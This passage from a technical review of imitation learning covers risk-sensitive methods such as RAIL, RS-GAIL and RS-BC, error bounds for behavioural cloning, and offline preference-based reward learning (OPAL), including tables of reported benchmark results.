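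Like GAIL, RAIL needs new trajectories from the current policy in every round. The demonstrations can't replace them because the tail-risk term measures the learner's own tail risk, and the demonstrations contain none of the learner's runs. Santara and colleagues acknowledge this requirement and suggest training in a simulator when real-world practice is unacceptable.

Santara and colleagues tested RAIL on five simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The table gives the average return over the worst 10% of runs. They report costs, so the signs are reversed here to make higher numbers better.

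| Task | Demonstrator | GAIL | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −6.34 | −13.25 | −9.41 |
| Hopper | 2,675 | 1,348 | 3,728 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,357 | 2,221 | 2,946 |
| Walker | 2,311 | 3,359 | 3,940 |
| Humanoid | 4,591 | 1,299 | 4,640 |

RAIL had lower tail risk than GAIL on every task and lower tail risk than the demonstrator on three. Its average performance improved about as quickly as GAIL's during training. But each figure comes from only 50 runs, so the worst 10% is five runs. On Hopper, where the demonstrator's VaR was 3,755, a single early fall can lower the CVaR by about 750. On Walker, the VaRs of the demonstrator, GAIL and RAIL were all within 90 of each other, so the large differences in CVaR come from a handful of runs.

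### The demonstrator's tail as a limit (RS-GAIL)

RAIL reduces the learner's tail risk whatever the demonstrator's attitude to risk, which Santara and colleagues intended. Lacotte and colleagues set a different goal. They want the lowest average cost among policies whose tail is no worse than the demonstrator's:

$$\min_\pi\;\mathbb{E}[C^\pi]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{CVaR}_\alpha[C^\pi]\le\text{CVaR}_\alpha[C^{\pi_E}]$$

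Here C^π is the random total cost of a run, and the CVaR is the average cost over the most costly share α of runs. Because the true cost function is again unknown, risk-sensitive GAIL (RS-GAIL) trains the learner against an adversary that searches for the cost function under which the learner compares worst with the demonstrator. Both are measured by their mean cost plus λ times their CVaR. RAIL instead compares the learner's risk-adjusted cost with the demonstrator's average cost, so it does not use the demonstrator's tail.

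In the exact version of the problem, λ would rise until the learner satisfied the constraint. Lacotte and colleagues instead try a few fixed values, so training penalises a worse tail but doesn't prevent one. The penalty can also be weak. With a tail of 30% and λ = 0.5, which they used for two control tasks, a run in the tail counts 2.7 times as much as any other run. With λ = 0.05, which they used for two robot tasks, it counts only 1.2 times as much.

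Like RAIL, RS-GAIL needs to interact with the environment. It collects 100 trajectories from the current policy in every round. On the CartPole task, this comes to about 40,000 simulated trajectories, compared with 100 demonstrations.

Lacotte and colleagues also question the evidence for RAIL. They used the same GAIL code as Santara and colleagues but did not find tails as poor as those Santara and colleagues reported. They point out that the MuJoCo tasks are deterministic, so the policy's random choices are the only source of risk. One of RAIL's published gradient formulas also appears to be wrong, and they corrected it for their comparison.

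Lacotte and colleagues added noise to the tasks for their own tests. In CartPole, a push in one direction was sometimes up to eight times as strong as intended. In Pendulum, the motor sometimes applied too much torque. In Hopper and Walker, the costs became random, and the noise was larger in situations that the demonstrator rarely visited. This design makes the demonstrator's usual behavior relatively safe, although they had trained the demonstrator on the original tasks without noise.

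The table gives the average return over the worst 30% of runs, again with signs reversed, and 95% confidence intervals over ten random seeds. The figures are averages over the last 100 policies of each training run.

| Task | Demonstrator | GAIL | RAIL | RS-GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 294 | 109 ± 36 | 163 ± 19 | 208 ± 17 |
| Pendulum | −401 | −1,495 ± 46 | −1,527 ± 56 | −1,419 ± 58 |
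| Hopper | 5,590 | 4,913 ± 231 | 5,141 ± 215 | 5,202 ± 222 |
| Walker | 6,440 | 5,341 ± 352 | 6,012 ± 215 | 6,111 ± 202 |

RS-GAIL had the best tail of the learned policies on all four tasks, but its interval overlapped RAIL's on every task except CartPole. On Hopper, RAIL scored slightly higher on the combined measure that RS-GAIL optimises (5,895 against 5,882). RS-GAIL's tail was worse than the demonstrator's on all four tasks, so the method did not achieve what it was designed to do.

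The results improve if they include only the ten best of the last 100 policies. RS-GAIL then matched the demonstrator's tail risk on both Hopper (5,595) and Walker (6,451). But choosing those ten policies requires the true cost function, which an imitation learner doesn't have.

### Inferring the demonstrator's attitude to risk

RAIL and RS-GAIL both require the user to fix the tail size beforehand, but the demonstrator may care about a smaller tail or weigh risks in some other way. In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017) infer the demonstrator's risk measure from behaviour, and can infer the cost function along with it.

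They assume that the demonstrator uses a coherent risk measure. Coherent risk measures, which include the average and CVaR, satisfy four conditions. One is that the risk of two uncertain costs combined is never greater than the sum of their separate risks. Every coherent risk measure equals the expected cost under the worst distribution in some set.

For example, suppose an action costs 10 with 10% probability and nothing otherwise, so its average cost is 1. If the set allows the probability of any outcome to at most double, the worst distribution gives the cost of 10 a probability of 20%, and the measured risk is 2. This equals the CVaR for the worst half of outcomes. A more cautious person has a larger set, so the method estimates the set from the person's choices.

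Singh and colleagues tested this with ten people in a driving simulator, who each had to follow an erratic car as closely as possible without hitting it. From about a minute of driving per person, the method reproduced styles ranging from highly risk-averse to risk-neutral. It also predicted the participants' driving better than a model that assumed they were risk-neutral, especially when a collision was possible.

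The method needs a dynamics model, including a list of possible disturbances, such as the manoeuvres of the car in front. Without the model, it could not calculate the outcomes the driver was weighing.

### Matching the whole return distribution

In *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) aim to match the entire distribution of the demonstrator's returns, which avoids having to choose a risk measure. They criticise RAIL and RS-GAIL for matching only the mean and one CVaR, which capture a narrow part of the demonstrator's risk attitude.

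They measure the error by the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. If the worst tenth of the learner's runs each score 3 less than the demonstrator's worst tenth and the rest are the same, the distance is 0.3. Formally,

$$\mathcal W(p,q)=\int_0^1\big|F_p^{-1}(u)-F_q^{-1}(u)\big|\,du$$

where F⁻¹(u) is the return at quantile u, so that F⁻¹(0.05) marks the edge of the worst 5%.

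A small distance limits the error in every tail. The gap between two CVaRs is at most the average gap between the quantiles in the worst share α. The quantile gaps within that share can't add up to more than the gaps over the whole distribution, which add up to the Wasserstein distance ε. Dividing by α gives

$$\big|\text{CVaR}_\alpha(p)-\text{CVaR}_\alpha(q)\big|\;\le\;\frac{\varepsilon}{\alpha}$$

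A Wasserstein distance of 0.1 therefore allows a gap of up to 0.1/0.05 = 2 in the worst 5% of runs. The gap reaches 2 when the learner's worst 5% of runs each score 2 less than the demonstrator's and all the other runs match. In Lazzati and Metelli's setting, the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, so a gap of 2 is large in a five-step task. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 would require a Wasserstein distance of at most 0.005.

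Total variation distance is a stricter measure of error, because it treats returns of 1 and 1.001 as completely different. Lazzati and Metelli construct a problem in which the number of demonstrations needed to make this distance small grows exponentially with the number of steps. With 11 states and 10 steps, almost a billion demonstrations still leave an expected error of at least 0.18 (on a scale from 0 to 1), even when the learner knows the dynamics and the reward.

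### Why a policy needs the running total

RAIL and RS-GAIL train Markovian policies, which choose actions from the current state alone. (Lazzati and Metelli's policies may also depend on the step number.) Markovian policies can match the demonstrator's averages, because every policy has a Markovian counterpart with the same occupancy measure, but they may be unable to match the demonstrator's return distribution.

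Lazzati and Metelli prove this with a three-step task. The first step pays nothing, and chance then leads to one of two states, which pay 1 and 0. Both lead to the same final state, where one action pays 0 and the other pays 1. The demonstrator always takes the action that brings the total to 1. A Markovian policy can't do this, because the final state doesn't show what the previous one paid. If the policy takes the action that pays 1 with probability q, its returns are:

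| Total return | Demonstrator | Markovian policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | (1 − q)/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0 | q/2 |

For every q, half of the learner's probability is one unit away from the demonstrator's return, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.5. With q = 1/2, the policy can match the demonstrator's occupancy measure and average return exactly, but its return in the worst quarter of runs is 0, compared with 1 for the demonstrator.

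The problem disappears if the policy can also use the reward collected so far. In the final state, if the running total is 1, it takes the action with reward 0, and if the total is 0, it takes the action with reward 1. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this works in general. If the policy chooses actions with the same frequencies as the demonstrator for each combination of step, state and running total, then the joint distribution of state and running total matches the demonstrator's at every step. The final returns therefore have the same distribution too. The policy can ignore the rest of the history, even if the demonstrator used it.

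The running total can take very many values, because each possible history may have its own. Lazzati and Metelli therefore round each reward to the nearest multiple of a small number θ. Over H steps, this leaves about H/θ possible totals and adds at most Hθ to the Wasserstein distance. With five steps and θ = 0.05, there are about 100 totals and the added distance is at most 0.25. A smaller θ reduces the error but increases the number of totals.

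### With and without the dynamics (RS-BC and RS-KT)

Risk-sensitive behaviour cloning (RS-BC) estimates this policy directly from the demonstrations. It counts how often the demonstrator took each action at each combination of step, state and rounded running total, and uses these frequencies as its policy. If a combination never appears in the demonstrations, it chooses an action at random. The method is ordinary cloning with the running total added to the state. Training is offline because it needs no dynamics model or rollouts, but the reward function must be known to calculate the totals.

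Risk-sensitive imitation with known transitions (RS-KT) adds up the rewards in each recorded trajectory to estimate the demonstrator's return distribution. It then solves a linear program for the policy whose returns come closest to that distribution. As in BROIL, the program searches over occupancy measures, and its flow constraints contain the transition probabilities, but each of its states pairs an original state with a running total of rewards.

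For a Wasserstein error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, the sufficient numbers of demonstrations grow as follows, leaving out constants and, for RS-BC, further logarithmic factors:

$$N_{\text{RS-BC}}\sim\frac{SH^6\ln\frac1\delta}{\varepsilon^3}\Big(A+\ln\frac1\delta\Big),\qquad N_{\text{RS-KT}}\sim\frac{H^2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac1\delta$$

S is the number of states and A the number of actions. The number of demonstrations RS-KT needs depends on neither, because it uses them only to estimate the distribution of a single quantity, the return, whereas RS-BC has to learn what to do in every state that matters.

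With two states, two actions, five steps, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, these expressions give about 470 million demonstrations for RS-BC and 7,500 for RS-KT. The constants and logarithms in the proof raise RS-BC's number to about 50 trillion. Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.005, as the worst 5% might require, multiplies the number by 8,000 for RS-BC and by 400 for RS-KT. This many demonstrations are enough in the worst case, but Lazzati and Metelli have no matching lower bounds to show that they are necessary.

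RS-KT is efficient, but it uses only the returns from the demonstrations, so it may choose actions that the demonstrator would never have taken, as long as the returns match. Its objective does not preserve behaviour that the known reward leaves out. RS-BC also needs the reward to compute its running totals, but it copies the demonstrator's actions.

### Simulations with random problems

Lazzati and Metelli tested both methods on small random problems, with demonstrators whose actions depended on the history. They compared the methods with ordinary cloning and with MIMIC-MD, a standard imitation method that is given the dynamics. The table gives the average Wasserstein distance over 50 problems with two states, two actions and five steps, using θ = 0.05.

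| Method | 20 demonstrations | 300 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RS-BC | 0.081 | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| RS-KT | 0.095 | 0.030 | 0.011 |
| Cloning | 0.099 | 0.072 | 0.068 |
| MIMIC-MD | 0.127 | 0.074 | 0.068 |

The distances are far smaller than the worst-case theory suggests. RS-BC averaged a distance of less than 0.1 with 20 demonstrations. Cloning and MIMIC-MD stopped improving at about 0.07 because their policies are Markovian, which more data can't correct. After 10,000 demonstrations, the CVaR inequality limits the average gap in the worst 5% to at most 0.1 for RS-BC and 1.36 for cloning.

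RS-BC did slightly better than RS-KT here, although it had less information. With only two states, it had little to learn. It was also less sensitive to coarse rounding. With θ = 0.5 and 10,000 demonstrations, its distance rose to 0.022, while RS-KT's rose to 0.106, worse than ordinary cloning.

The order changed in problems with 300 states and five actions. RS-BC's distance stayed near 0.17, even with 10,000 demonstrations. The linear program was too slow to run at this size, so Lazzati and Metelli measured only the error of RS-KT's first step, which estimates the demonstrator's return distribution. That error fell from 0.169 with 20 demonstrations to 0.024 with 1,000. An exact solution of the program would have at most about twice that error, apart from the effect of rounding.

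When the demonstrator was Markovian, ordinary cloning had the smallest distance of all the methods, 0.085 after 20 demonstrations and 0.003 after 10,000. The demonstrator's choices didn't depend on the running total, so estimating separate frequencies for each total wasted data. Cloning is the simplest offline method and doesn't need the reward, and it may be enough to match the tail risk of a demonstrator who reacts only to the current state. Users may find it hard to tell whether a human demonstrator behaves this way.

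All of these problems have finitely many states and actions, and Lazzati and Metelli used no real-world data. They leave versions for large or continuous environments to future work.

### When the reward is unknown

RS-BC and RS-KT assume a known reward, which is a strong assumption in apprenticeship learning. Lazzati and Metelli extend both methods to rewards that come from a known finite list or are linear in known features. For a completely unknown reward, they require the learner to match the demonstrator's return distribution under every possible reward function simultaneously. The number of demonstrations needed to estimate all of these distributions grows only in proportion to SAH³/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. But turning the estimates into a policy requires knowing the dynamics and solving a much harder optimisation problem, for which they have no practical algorithm.

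Wu, Zhao and Wu (2025), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, offer a practical offline method for this case but give no bound on the tail. They treat the reward for each state and action as random and learn its distribution along with the policy. They look for rewards under which the demonstrator's returns dominate the learner's, meaning that the demonstrator is at least as likely to exceed any given return. The policy then maximises a risk measure under the learned rewards, by default CVaR for the worst 5%.

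The method avoids rollouts by taking states from the demonstrations and sampling the learner's actions in those states. Its return samples therefore leave out the states that the learner's own mistakes would lead to. The learner's policy is also Markovian, so it may be unable to match a demonstrator who reacts to past rewards.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that incur random penalties for risky movement. A running robot had a 10% chance of a penalty of 70 at each step above a speed limit. With ten demonstrations from a risk-averse policy, their method scored 3,469 on this task, compared with 2,828 for cloning and 3,540 for the demonstrator. On a hopping robot, the scores were 886, 346 and 892. These scores are averages, so they aren't direct evidence about the tail. Over 200 runs of the running task, the method's returns were distributed more like the demonstrator's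 than were the returns of a method that matched only the mean. The researchers also prove a convergence rate for training, but they don't bound how much worse the learner's tail could be than the demonstrator's.

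## What behavioural cloning guarantees without interaction

Behavioural cloning is the simplest fully offline method with a performance bound. The bound limits how far the learner's average return can fall below the demonstrator's. Its size depends on how quickly small mistakes compound. Depending on the conditions, the error may not grow with task length at all, or it may grow exponentially with the number of steps.

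### The quadratic bound

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the loss from compounding errors can grow with the square of the number of steps.

Suppose a task has H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given state. Let ε be the share of steps on the demonstrator's own trajectories where the learner would choose a different action. The bound then takes three steps to derive:

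1. The two disagree on Hε steps of an average trajectory, so the chance of at least one disagreement is at most Hε.
2. Until the first disagreement, the learner takes the same actions in the same states and collects the same rewards.
3. After the first disagreement, the learner can lose at most H.

Multiplying the chance by the loss gives

$$J(\pi_E)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\; H\varepsilon\cdot H \;=\; H^2\varepsilon$$

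where J is the average return, π_E is the demonstrator's policy and π̂ is the learner's. With 100 steps and a 1% error rate, the possible loss is 100, which is the whole return. A policy that chooses correctly 99% of the time may therefore have no useful guarantee.

The worst case can really happen. If the learner always errs on the first step and would agree with the demonstrator on the other 99, its error rate is 1%, but it may never reach those 99 states. Other patterns of error are less costly:

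| Pattern of mistakes, at a 1% error rate | Expected loss over 100 steps |
|---|---|
| The learner recovers after every mistake | 1 |
| Each prediction depends on the previous one | 29 |
| A 1% chance of error at each step, and no reward after the first error | 37 |
| An error on the first step of every run, and no reward afterwards | 100 |

The second row uses a formula from a sequence-prediction example cited in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010). The third row follows an informal argument in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020).

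Ross and colleagues also give a bound for tasks that allow recovery. If a single mistake adds at most u to the loss when the demonstrator takes over afterwards, the learner's loss is at most uHε. With u = 5, the example's bound falls from 100 to 5. But ε is now the error rate in the states that the learner itself visits, and measuring it requires running the learner and asking the demonstrator for the right actions, as DAgger does. If one mistake can ruin the rest of a run, u is about as large as H and the advantage disappears.

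### Known and unknown dynamics

For problems with a finite number of states, S, Rajaraman and colleagues show how many demonstrations cloning needs to reach a given error rate, which can't be read off the quadratic bound. If the demonstrator is deterministic, cloning can copy the right action for every state demonstrated at a given step, so it errs only in the others.

A state that the demonstrator visits with probability p is missing from all N demonstrations with probability (1 − p)^N. It therefore adds at most p(1 − p)^N to the expected error rate, which is at most 0.37/N for any p. Summing over S states gives an expected error rate of at most 0.37S/N and, over H steps, an expected loss of at most 0.37SH²/N. With 50 states and 100 steps, about 184,000 demonstrations are enough to keep the expected loss below 1.

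Rajaraman and colleagues then asked whether any other method could do better. The table gives their results for deterministic demonstrators, leaving out constants. An upper bound is a loss that some method is guaranteed not to exceed, and a lower bound is a loss that every method must reach or exceed on at least one problem.

| What the learner has | Upper bound | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | SH²/N | SH²/N |
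| A demonstrator it can question while it acts | SH²/N | SH²/N |
| Demonstrations and the exact dynamics | SH^1.5/N | SH/N |

In the worst case, therefore, questioning the demonstrator doesn't help. In an unvisited state, the learner has no data on what the demonstrator would do or where its own actions lead. This is consistent with the results for DAgger, because the learner can't recover in the worst-case problems.

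Knowing the dynamics does help, by a factor of at least √H, or 10 for a task of 100 steps. MIMIC-MD, the comparison method from the last section, achieves this. It splits the demonstrations into two halves and copies the demonstrator in every state that appears in the first half. For the remaining states, it looks for a policy that would visit them and take each action there as often as the demonstrator did in the second half. The learner can calculate its own visit frequencies from the transition probabilities, so it needs no rollouts. Rajaraman and colleagues add that approximate transition probabilities also work, but introduce an extra error term. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) later proved that H^1.5 is the best possible rate when the dynamics are known.

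### Avoiding the horizon penalty

In 2024, Foster, Block and Misra found that cloning can avoid the penalty for long tasks if it minimises the log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the demonstrator's actions. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, explain the result in terms of whole trajectories. The log-probability of a trajectory τ under a policy π is

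$$\log P^{\pi}(\tau)=\log\rho(s_1)+\sum_{h}\log\pi(a_h\mid s_h)+\sum_{h}\log P(s_{h+1}\mid s_h,a_h)$$

where ρ is the distribution of starting states. The policy appears only in the middle sum. Minimising the log loss therefore finds the policy that makes the recorded trajectories most probable, even though the learner doesn't know the dynamics.

The deterministic case has a short proof. Suppose the learner chooses from a finite class Π of policies, one of which is the demonstrator's. A policy that departs from the demonstrator somewhere in a share p of runs has at most a probability of e^(−pN) of matching all N demonstrations. Adding up this chance over the whole class shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every policy that matches the demonstrations satisfies

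$$p\le\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N},\qquad J(\pi_E)-J(\hat\pi)\le R\,\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}$$

where R is the largest possible return. The older argument bounded the error rate per step and then multiplied by H twice, once for the number of chances to err and once for the loss. This argument bounds the chance of any error in a run directly, so the first factor disappears. The second remains inside R, but it disappears too if the reward is a single point for completing the task.

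With 50 states and four actions, there are 4^50 policies that ignore the step number. About 7,200 demonstrations then ensure, with 95% confidence, that the learner departs from the demonstrator in at most 1% of runs, however long the runs are. If the policy can use a different rule at each of 100 steps, ln|Π| is 100 times as large and the number of demonstrations rises to about 693,000. This is why the result is compatible with Rajaraman and colleagues' lower bound, which applies when the demonstrator's rule can change at every step. Avoiding the horizon penalty therefore requires both a bounded total reward and a policy class that doesn't grow with the length of the task, such as a single neural network used at every step.

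For a demonstrator who acts randomly, the bound shrinks as 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. According to *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026), this rate is unavoidable if the demonstrator may be suboptimal.

### Trading demonstrations for interaction

If cloning is this efficient, interaction needs some other advantage to be worthwhile. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, find one in problems where the reward is simpler than the policy. Their method, MB-AIL, repeats four steps:

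1. Run the current policy once. **Needs interaction.**
2. Choose a reward under which the demonstrator does better than the policies so far. Needs no further interaction.
3. Keep the dynamics models that explain the observed transitions almost as well as the best one. Needs no further interaction.
4. Choose the policy and model that together predict the highest return. Needs no further interaction.

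The last step is optimistic, so it sends the learner to states it has learned little about. This is useful in a simulator but can be dangerous on a road.

Li and colleagues scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. To come within Δ of the demonstrator, the method needs N demonstrations and K runs, where

$$N\sim\frac{\sigma_E^2\ln|\mathcal R|}{\Delta^2}+\frac{\ln|\mathcal R|}{\Delta},\qquad K\sim\frac{1+\sigma^2\big(d\ln|\mathcal P|+\ln|\mathcal R|\big)}{\Delta^2}$$

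These expressions omit constants, logarithmic factors and a smaller term in K. ℛ is the class of candidate rewards, 𝒫 is the class of candidate dynamics models, and d measures how hard the models are to tell apart by exploring. σ_E² is the largest variance of the demonstrator's return under any candidate reward, and σ² is the largest for any policy. Demonstrations mainly help identify the reward, and interaction mainly helps learn the dynamics.

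This example uses the policy class above, 1,000 candidate rewards, a tolerance of 0.01 and the highest possible variance, 0.25. If the demonstrator acts randomly, the formulas give about 173,000 demonstrations for cloning and 18,000 for MB-AIL. If the demonstrator is deterministic and only the environment is random, the number for cloning falls to about 6,900, while the number for MB-AIL stays at 18,000. This is because cloning only has to copy actions, whereas MB-AIL has to estimate how often the demonstrator reaches each state, which still depends on the environment's randomness.

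The paper also gives lower bounds. On its hardest problems, any method needs at least about

$$N\gtrsim\frac{\sigma_E^2}{\Delta^2},\qquad K\gtrsim\frac{\sigma^2(\ln|\mathcal P|)^2e^{-N}}{\Delta^2}$$

again leaving out constants. The factor e^(−N) makes the required interaction fall very quickly as demonstrations are added, and Li and colleagues note that the second bound becomes trivial when there are many. This limits what it can prove. With a tolerance of 0.005, a variance of 0.25 and ln|𝒫| = 30, 17 demonstrations reduce the second bound to less than one run, but the first bound already requires about 10,000. The lower bounds therefore don't show that a learner with enough demonstrations needs interaction as well. The evidence for interaction comes from the upper bounds and from experiments.

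Li and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots with 64 demonstrations per task. The table gives average returns over three random seeds and the number of interaction steps MB-AIL needed to reach its best performance.

| Task | Demonstrator | Cloning | GAIL | MB-AIL | Steps for MB-AIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,609 | 2,857 | 3,212 | 3,451 | 60,000 |
| Walker2d | 4,637 | 2,697 | 3,777 | 4,170 | 120,000 |
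| Humanoid | 5,885 | 343 | 1,614 | 5,816 | 90,000 |

On the humanoid, cloning achieved 6% of the demonstrator's return and MB-AIL achieved 99%. An earlier adversarial method without a dynamics model needed 2.4 to 3.5 times as many steps as MB-AIL. Another test supports the idea that rewards can be simpler than policies. Halving the width of the reward network hardly changed the return (4,110 instead of 4,170), but cutting the policy network from 1,024 to 256 units per layer reduced it to 705. These tests don't show how many more demonstrations cloning would have needed to match MB-AIL.

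### Continuous actions

The favourable results for cloning don't apply to continuous actions, such as the forces the robots in these tests choose. A learner can copy "turn left" exactly, but its steering angle will always be slightly off. If each step increases a deviation by 10%, an initial deviation of 0.001 grows to about 14 after 100 steps.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove that errors can grow exponentially even in stable systems, where disturbances die away by themselves. Their proof uses two systems, each with a demonstrator whose policy keeps that system stable but would destabilise the other. The data don't show which system the learner is in. Doing nothing would keep either system stable but would not imitate the demonstrator. In a simulation of such a system, doing nothing caused larger errors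 at first but eventually smaller ones than every learned policy.

The result covers every method that learns only from the demonstrator's data and returns a smooth, deterministic policy, including offline reinforcement learning. More complex policies can sometimes do better. In the simulation, errors grew more slowly for diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually refining random noise, and more slowly still when these policies committed to several actions at a time. Plain cloning also works if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the usual path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies both committing to several actions and spreading the demonstrations. But Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the system itself is unstable, no method using only the demonstrator's data can avoid exponential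 error growth on every problem. Knowing the dynamics can therefore help far more here than in problems with finitely many states, where it gains a factor of √H.

### When the assumptions fail

The log-loss guarantee assumes that the policy class contains the demonstrator's policy. This assumption fails if, for example, a human demonstrator sees or feels something that the robot's sensors don't record. More demonstrations can't correct this mismatch.

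The guarantee is also relative to whoever produced the data. Sriraman and colleagues consider demonstrations from a noisy version of a good demonstrator, with a share η of the actions coming from another source. Cloning can match the noisy version, but matching the good demonstrator from recordings alone can take about (1 − η)^−(H+2) times as many demonstrations. Over H = 100 steps, this factor is 2.8 for 1% noise and about 46,000 for 10% noise. If the learner can ask the noisy demonstrator about the states the learner reaches, the number needed grows only with the square of H. The section on MILO and ROIL deals with a different mismatch, where the logs cover the wrong states.

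The guarantees also require the environment to stay the same. A policy trained on dry roads may reach states on ice that its training data doesn't cover, and it could not learn how to act in them from any amount of dry-road data. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) lets the policy stop instead. The method collects several policies that agree with all the demonstrations, runs one of them, and stops as soon as another would act differently. To choose these policies, it needs recordings of the states the demonstrator visits in the new environment, but it doesn't need the demonstrator's actions or any trial runs of the learner.

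The method guarantees that the policy rarely stops in the old environment and that, in the new one, it does little worse than the demonstrator until it stops. For the example class of 4^50 policies, limiting both the stopping rate and the relative loss to 10% with 95% confidence takes about 10.5 million demonstrations and as many recordings from the new environment. The guarantee doesn't cover what happens after the policy stops, which matters when stopping is dangerous, as it is for a car in the fast lane.

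### From average return to safety

Even when all the assumptions hold, the bound only limits how far the learner's performance can differ from the demonstrator's. If the demonstrator crashes in 2% of runs and the learner departs from the demonstrator in at most 1%, the learner may crash in up to 3%. A user can't tell from the bound what the demonstrator's crash rate is or whether it is acceptable. An average loss of 1 out of 100 could also mean losing everything in one run out of 100. The last section explained when cloning also matches the demonstrator's tail.

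The formulas contain quantities that users can rarely determine. Nobody knows the effective size of the policy class for a large neural network, or whether that class contains a policy that matches a particular surgeon. The recovery cost u and the variance σ² depend on the environment and on rewards that the learner never sees.

Testing the finished policy on held-out demonstrations gives a guarantee that does not depend on the size of the policy class. If a deterministic demonstrator chooses among discrete actions and the learner matches every action in 300 such demonstrations, then with 95% confidence the learner departs from the demonstrator in less than 1% of runs. The test needs no simulator, and it takes far fewer demonstrations than the 7,200 above because it checks one policy rather than every policy in the class. With continuous actions, however, the learner can match the demonstrator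 only approximately, and a small error on recorded states may still grow exponentially once the policy runs.

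## Learning a reward and a policy offline from preferences (OPAL)

Cloning can only reproduce the recorded behaviour. A user who wants different behaviour from the same recordings has to say what the policy should aim for. Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021) proposed Offline Preference-based Apprenticeship Learning (OPAL), which gets this information from a person's comparisons of short recorded segments. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) extended the experiments and renamed the method OPRL, the name later papers use.

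### Choosing which segments to compare

The log needs no rewards or expert demonstrations, and it can even come from a policy that acts at random. OPAL has five steps, none of which needs a given dynamics model or new rollouts:

1. Cut the recorded trajectories into short segments and form a pool of pairs.
2. Ask a person which segment is better in a few random pairs, and fit several reward models to the answers with the Bradley-Terry likelihood.
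3. Find the pair whose answer would be most useful, ask about it and refit the models. Repeat until the budget for questions runs out.
4. Label every transition in the log with the learned reward.
5. Run an offline reinforcement learning algorithm on the labelled log.

OPAL needs several plausible reward models to estimate how useful an answer would be. Shin and colleagues tried an ensemble of seven neural networks with different random starting weights. They also tried a single network with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and ran it 30 times to get slightly different predictions.

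The simpler measure of a pair's usefulness is disagreement among the models' predictions. If a share p of the models predicts that the person will prefer the first segment, the score is p(1 − p). A four-to-three split among the seven models scores 4/7 × 3/7, or 0.24, while a six-to-one split scores 0.12 and a unanimous prediction scores 0. Of these three pairs, OPAL would select the one with the four-to-three split for the person to compare.

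Disagreement counts votes but ignores how confident each model is. The alternative, information gain, takes this into account:

$$I = H\Big(\frac1M\sum_i q_i\Big)-\frac1M\sum_i H(q_i)$$

Here q_i is the probability that model i gives to the first segment winning, M is the number of models, and H is entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. Suppose four models put the probability at 95% and three put it at 5%. The information gain is 0.70 bits, because every prediction is confident and the answer will contradict some of them. If the predictions are 51% and 49% instead, the disagreement score is still 0.24, but the information gain is only about 0.0003 bits, because every prediction is close to 50% and the answer would hardly distinguish between the models.

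### Good scores with no reward at all

Shin and colleagues also checked whether the standard benchmarks could test reward learning. They used D4RL, a collection of logged datasets for simulated tasks, and replaced every reward in a dataset with zero or with the dataset's average reward. They then ran advantage-weighted regression (AWR), an offline algorithm that imitates recorded actions but gives more weight to those that led to better returns than expected.

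| Log | True reward | Average reward everywhere | Zero everywhere | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-quality policy | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
| Halfcheetah, medium-quality policy | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
| Halfcheetah, random policy | 11 | −49 | −48 | −286 |
| Medium maze | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 |
| Merging traffic | 160.3 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 117.0 |

On the hopping robot, a constant reward did slightly better than the true one. Shin and colleagues kept only the logs where replacing the true reward with a trivial alternative lowered performance by at least 20% of the gap between the true-reward policy and the worst alternative (the 2021 version used 25%). Five of the 17 logs met this condition. On six others, the best trivial alternative did at least as well as the true reward.

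This undermines a common test of reward learning, in which researchers hide the rewards, learn new ones from preferences and check whether the resulting policy performs well. On the hopper log, a reward model that assigns every state the same reward would pass this test.

AWR's formula explains part of the result. AWR weights each recorded action by e^(A/β), where A is how far the return exceeded expectations and β is a constant. If every reward is zero, A is always zero and every action has a weight of 1, so AWR is identical to behavioural cloning. A constant positive reward can even be informative, as it is for the hopper. Its recordings stop when it falls, so longer runs have higher total rewards and AWR learns to keep the hopper upright.

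Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found a broader effect in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They used five algorithms to train about 16,000 policies on rewards that were zero, random or the negative of the true ones. These policies often beat cloning and sometimes beat policies trained on the true reward. Li and colleagues attribute this to pessimism, which favours actions that keep the policy within the recorded data over the long run, whatever the reward. If recordings stop after a failure, staying within the data also means avoiding failure.

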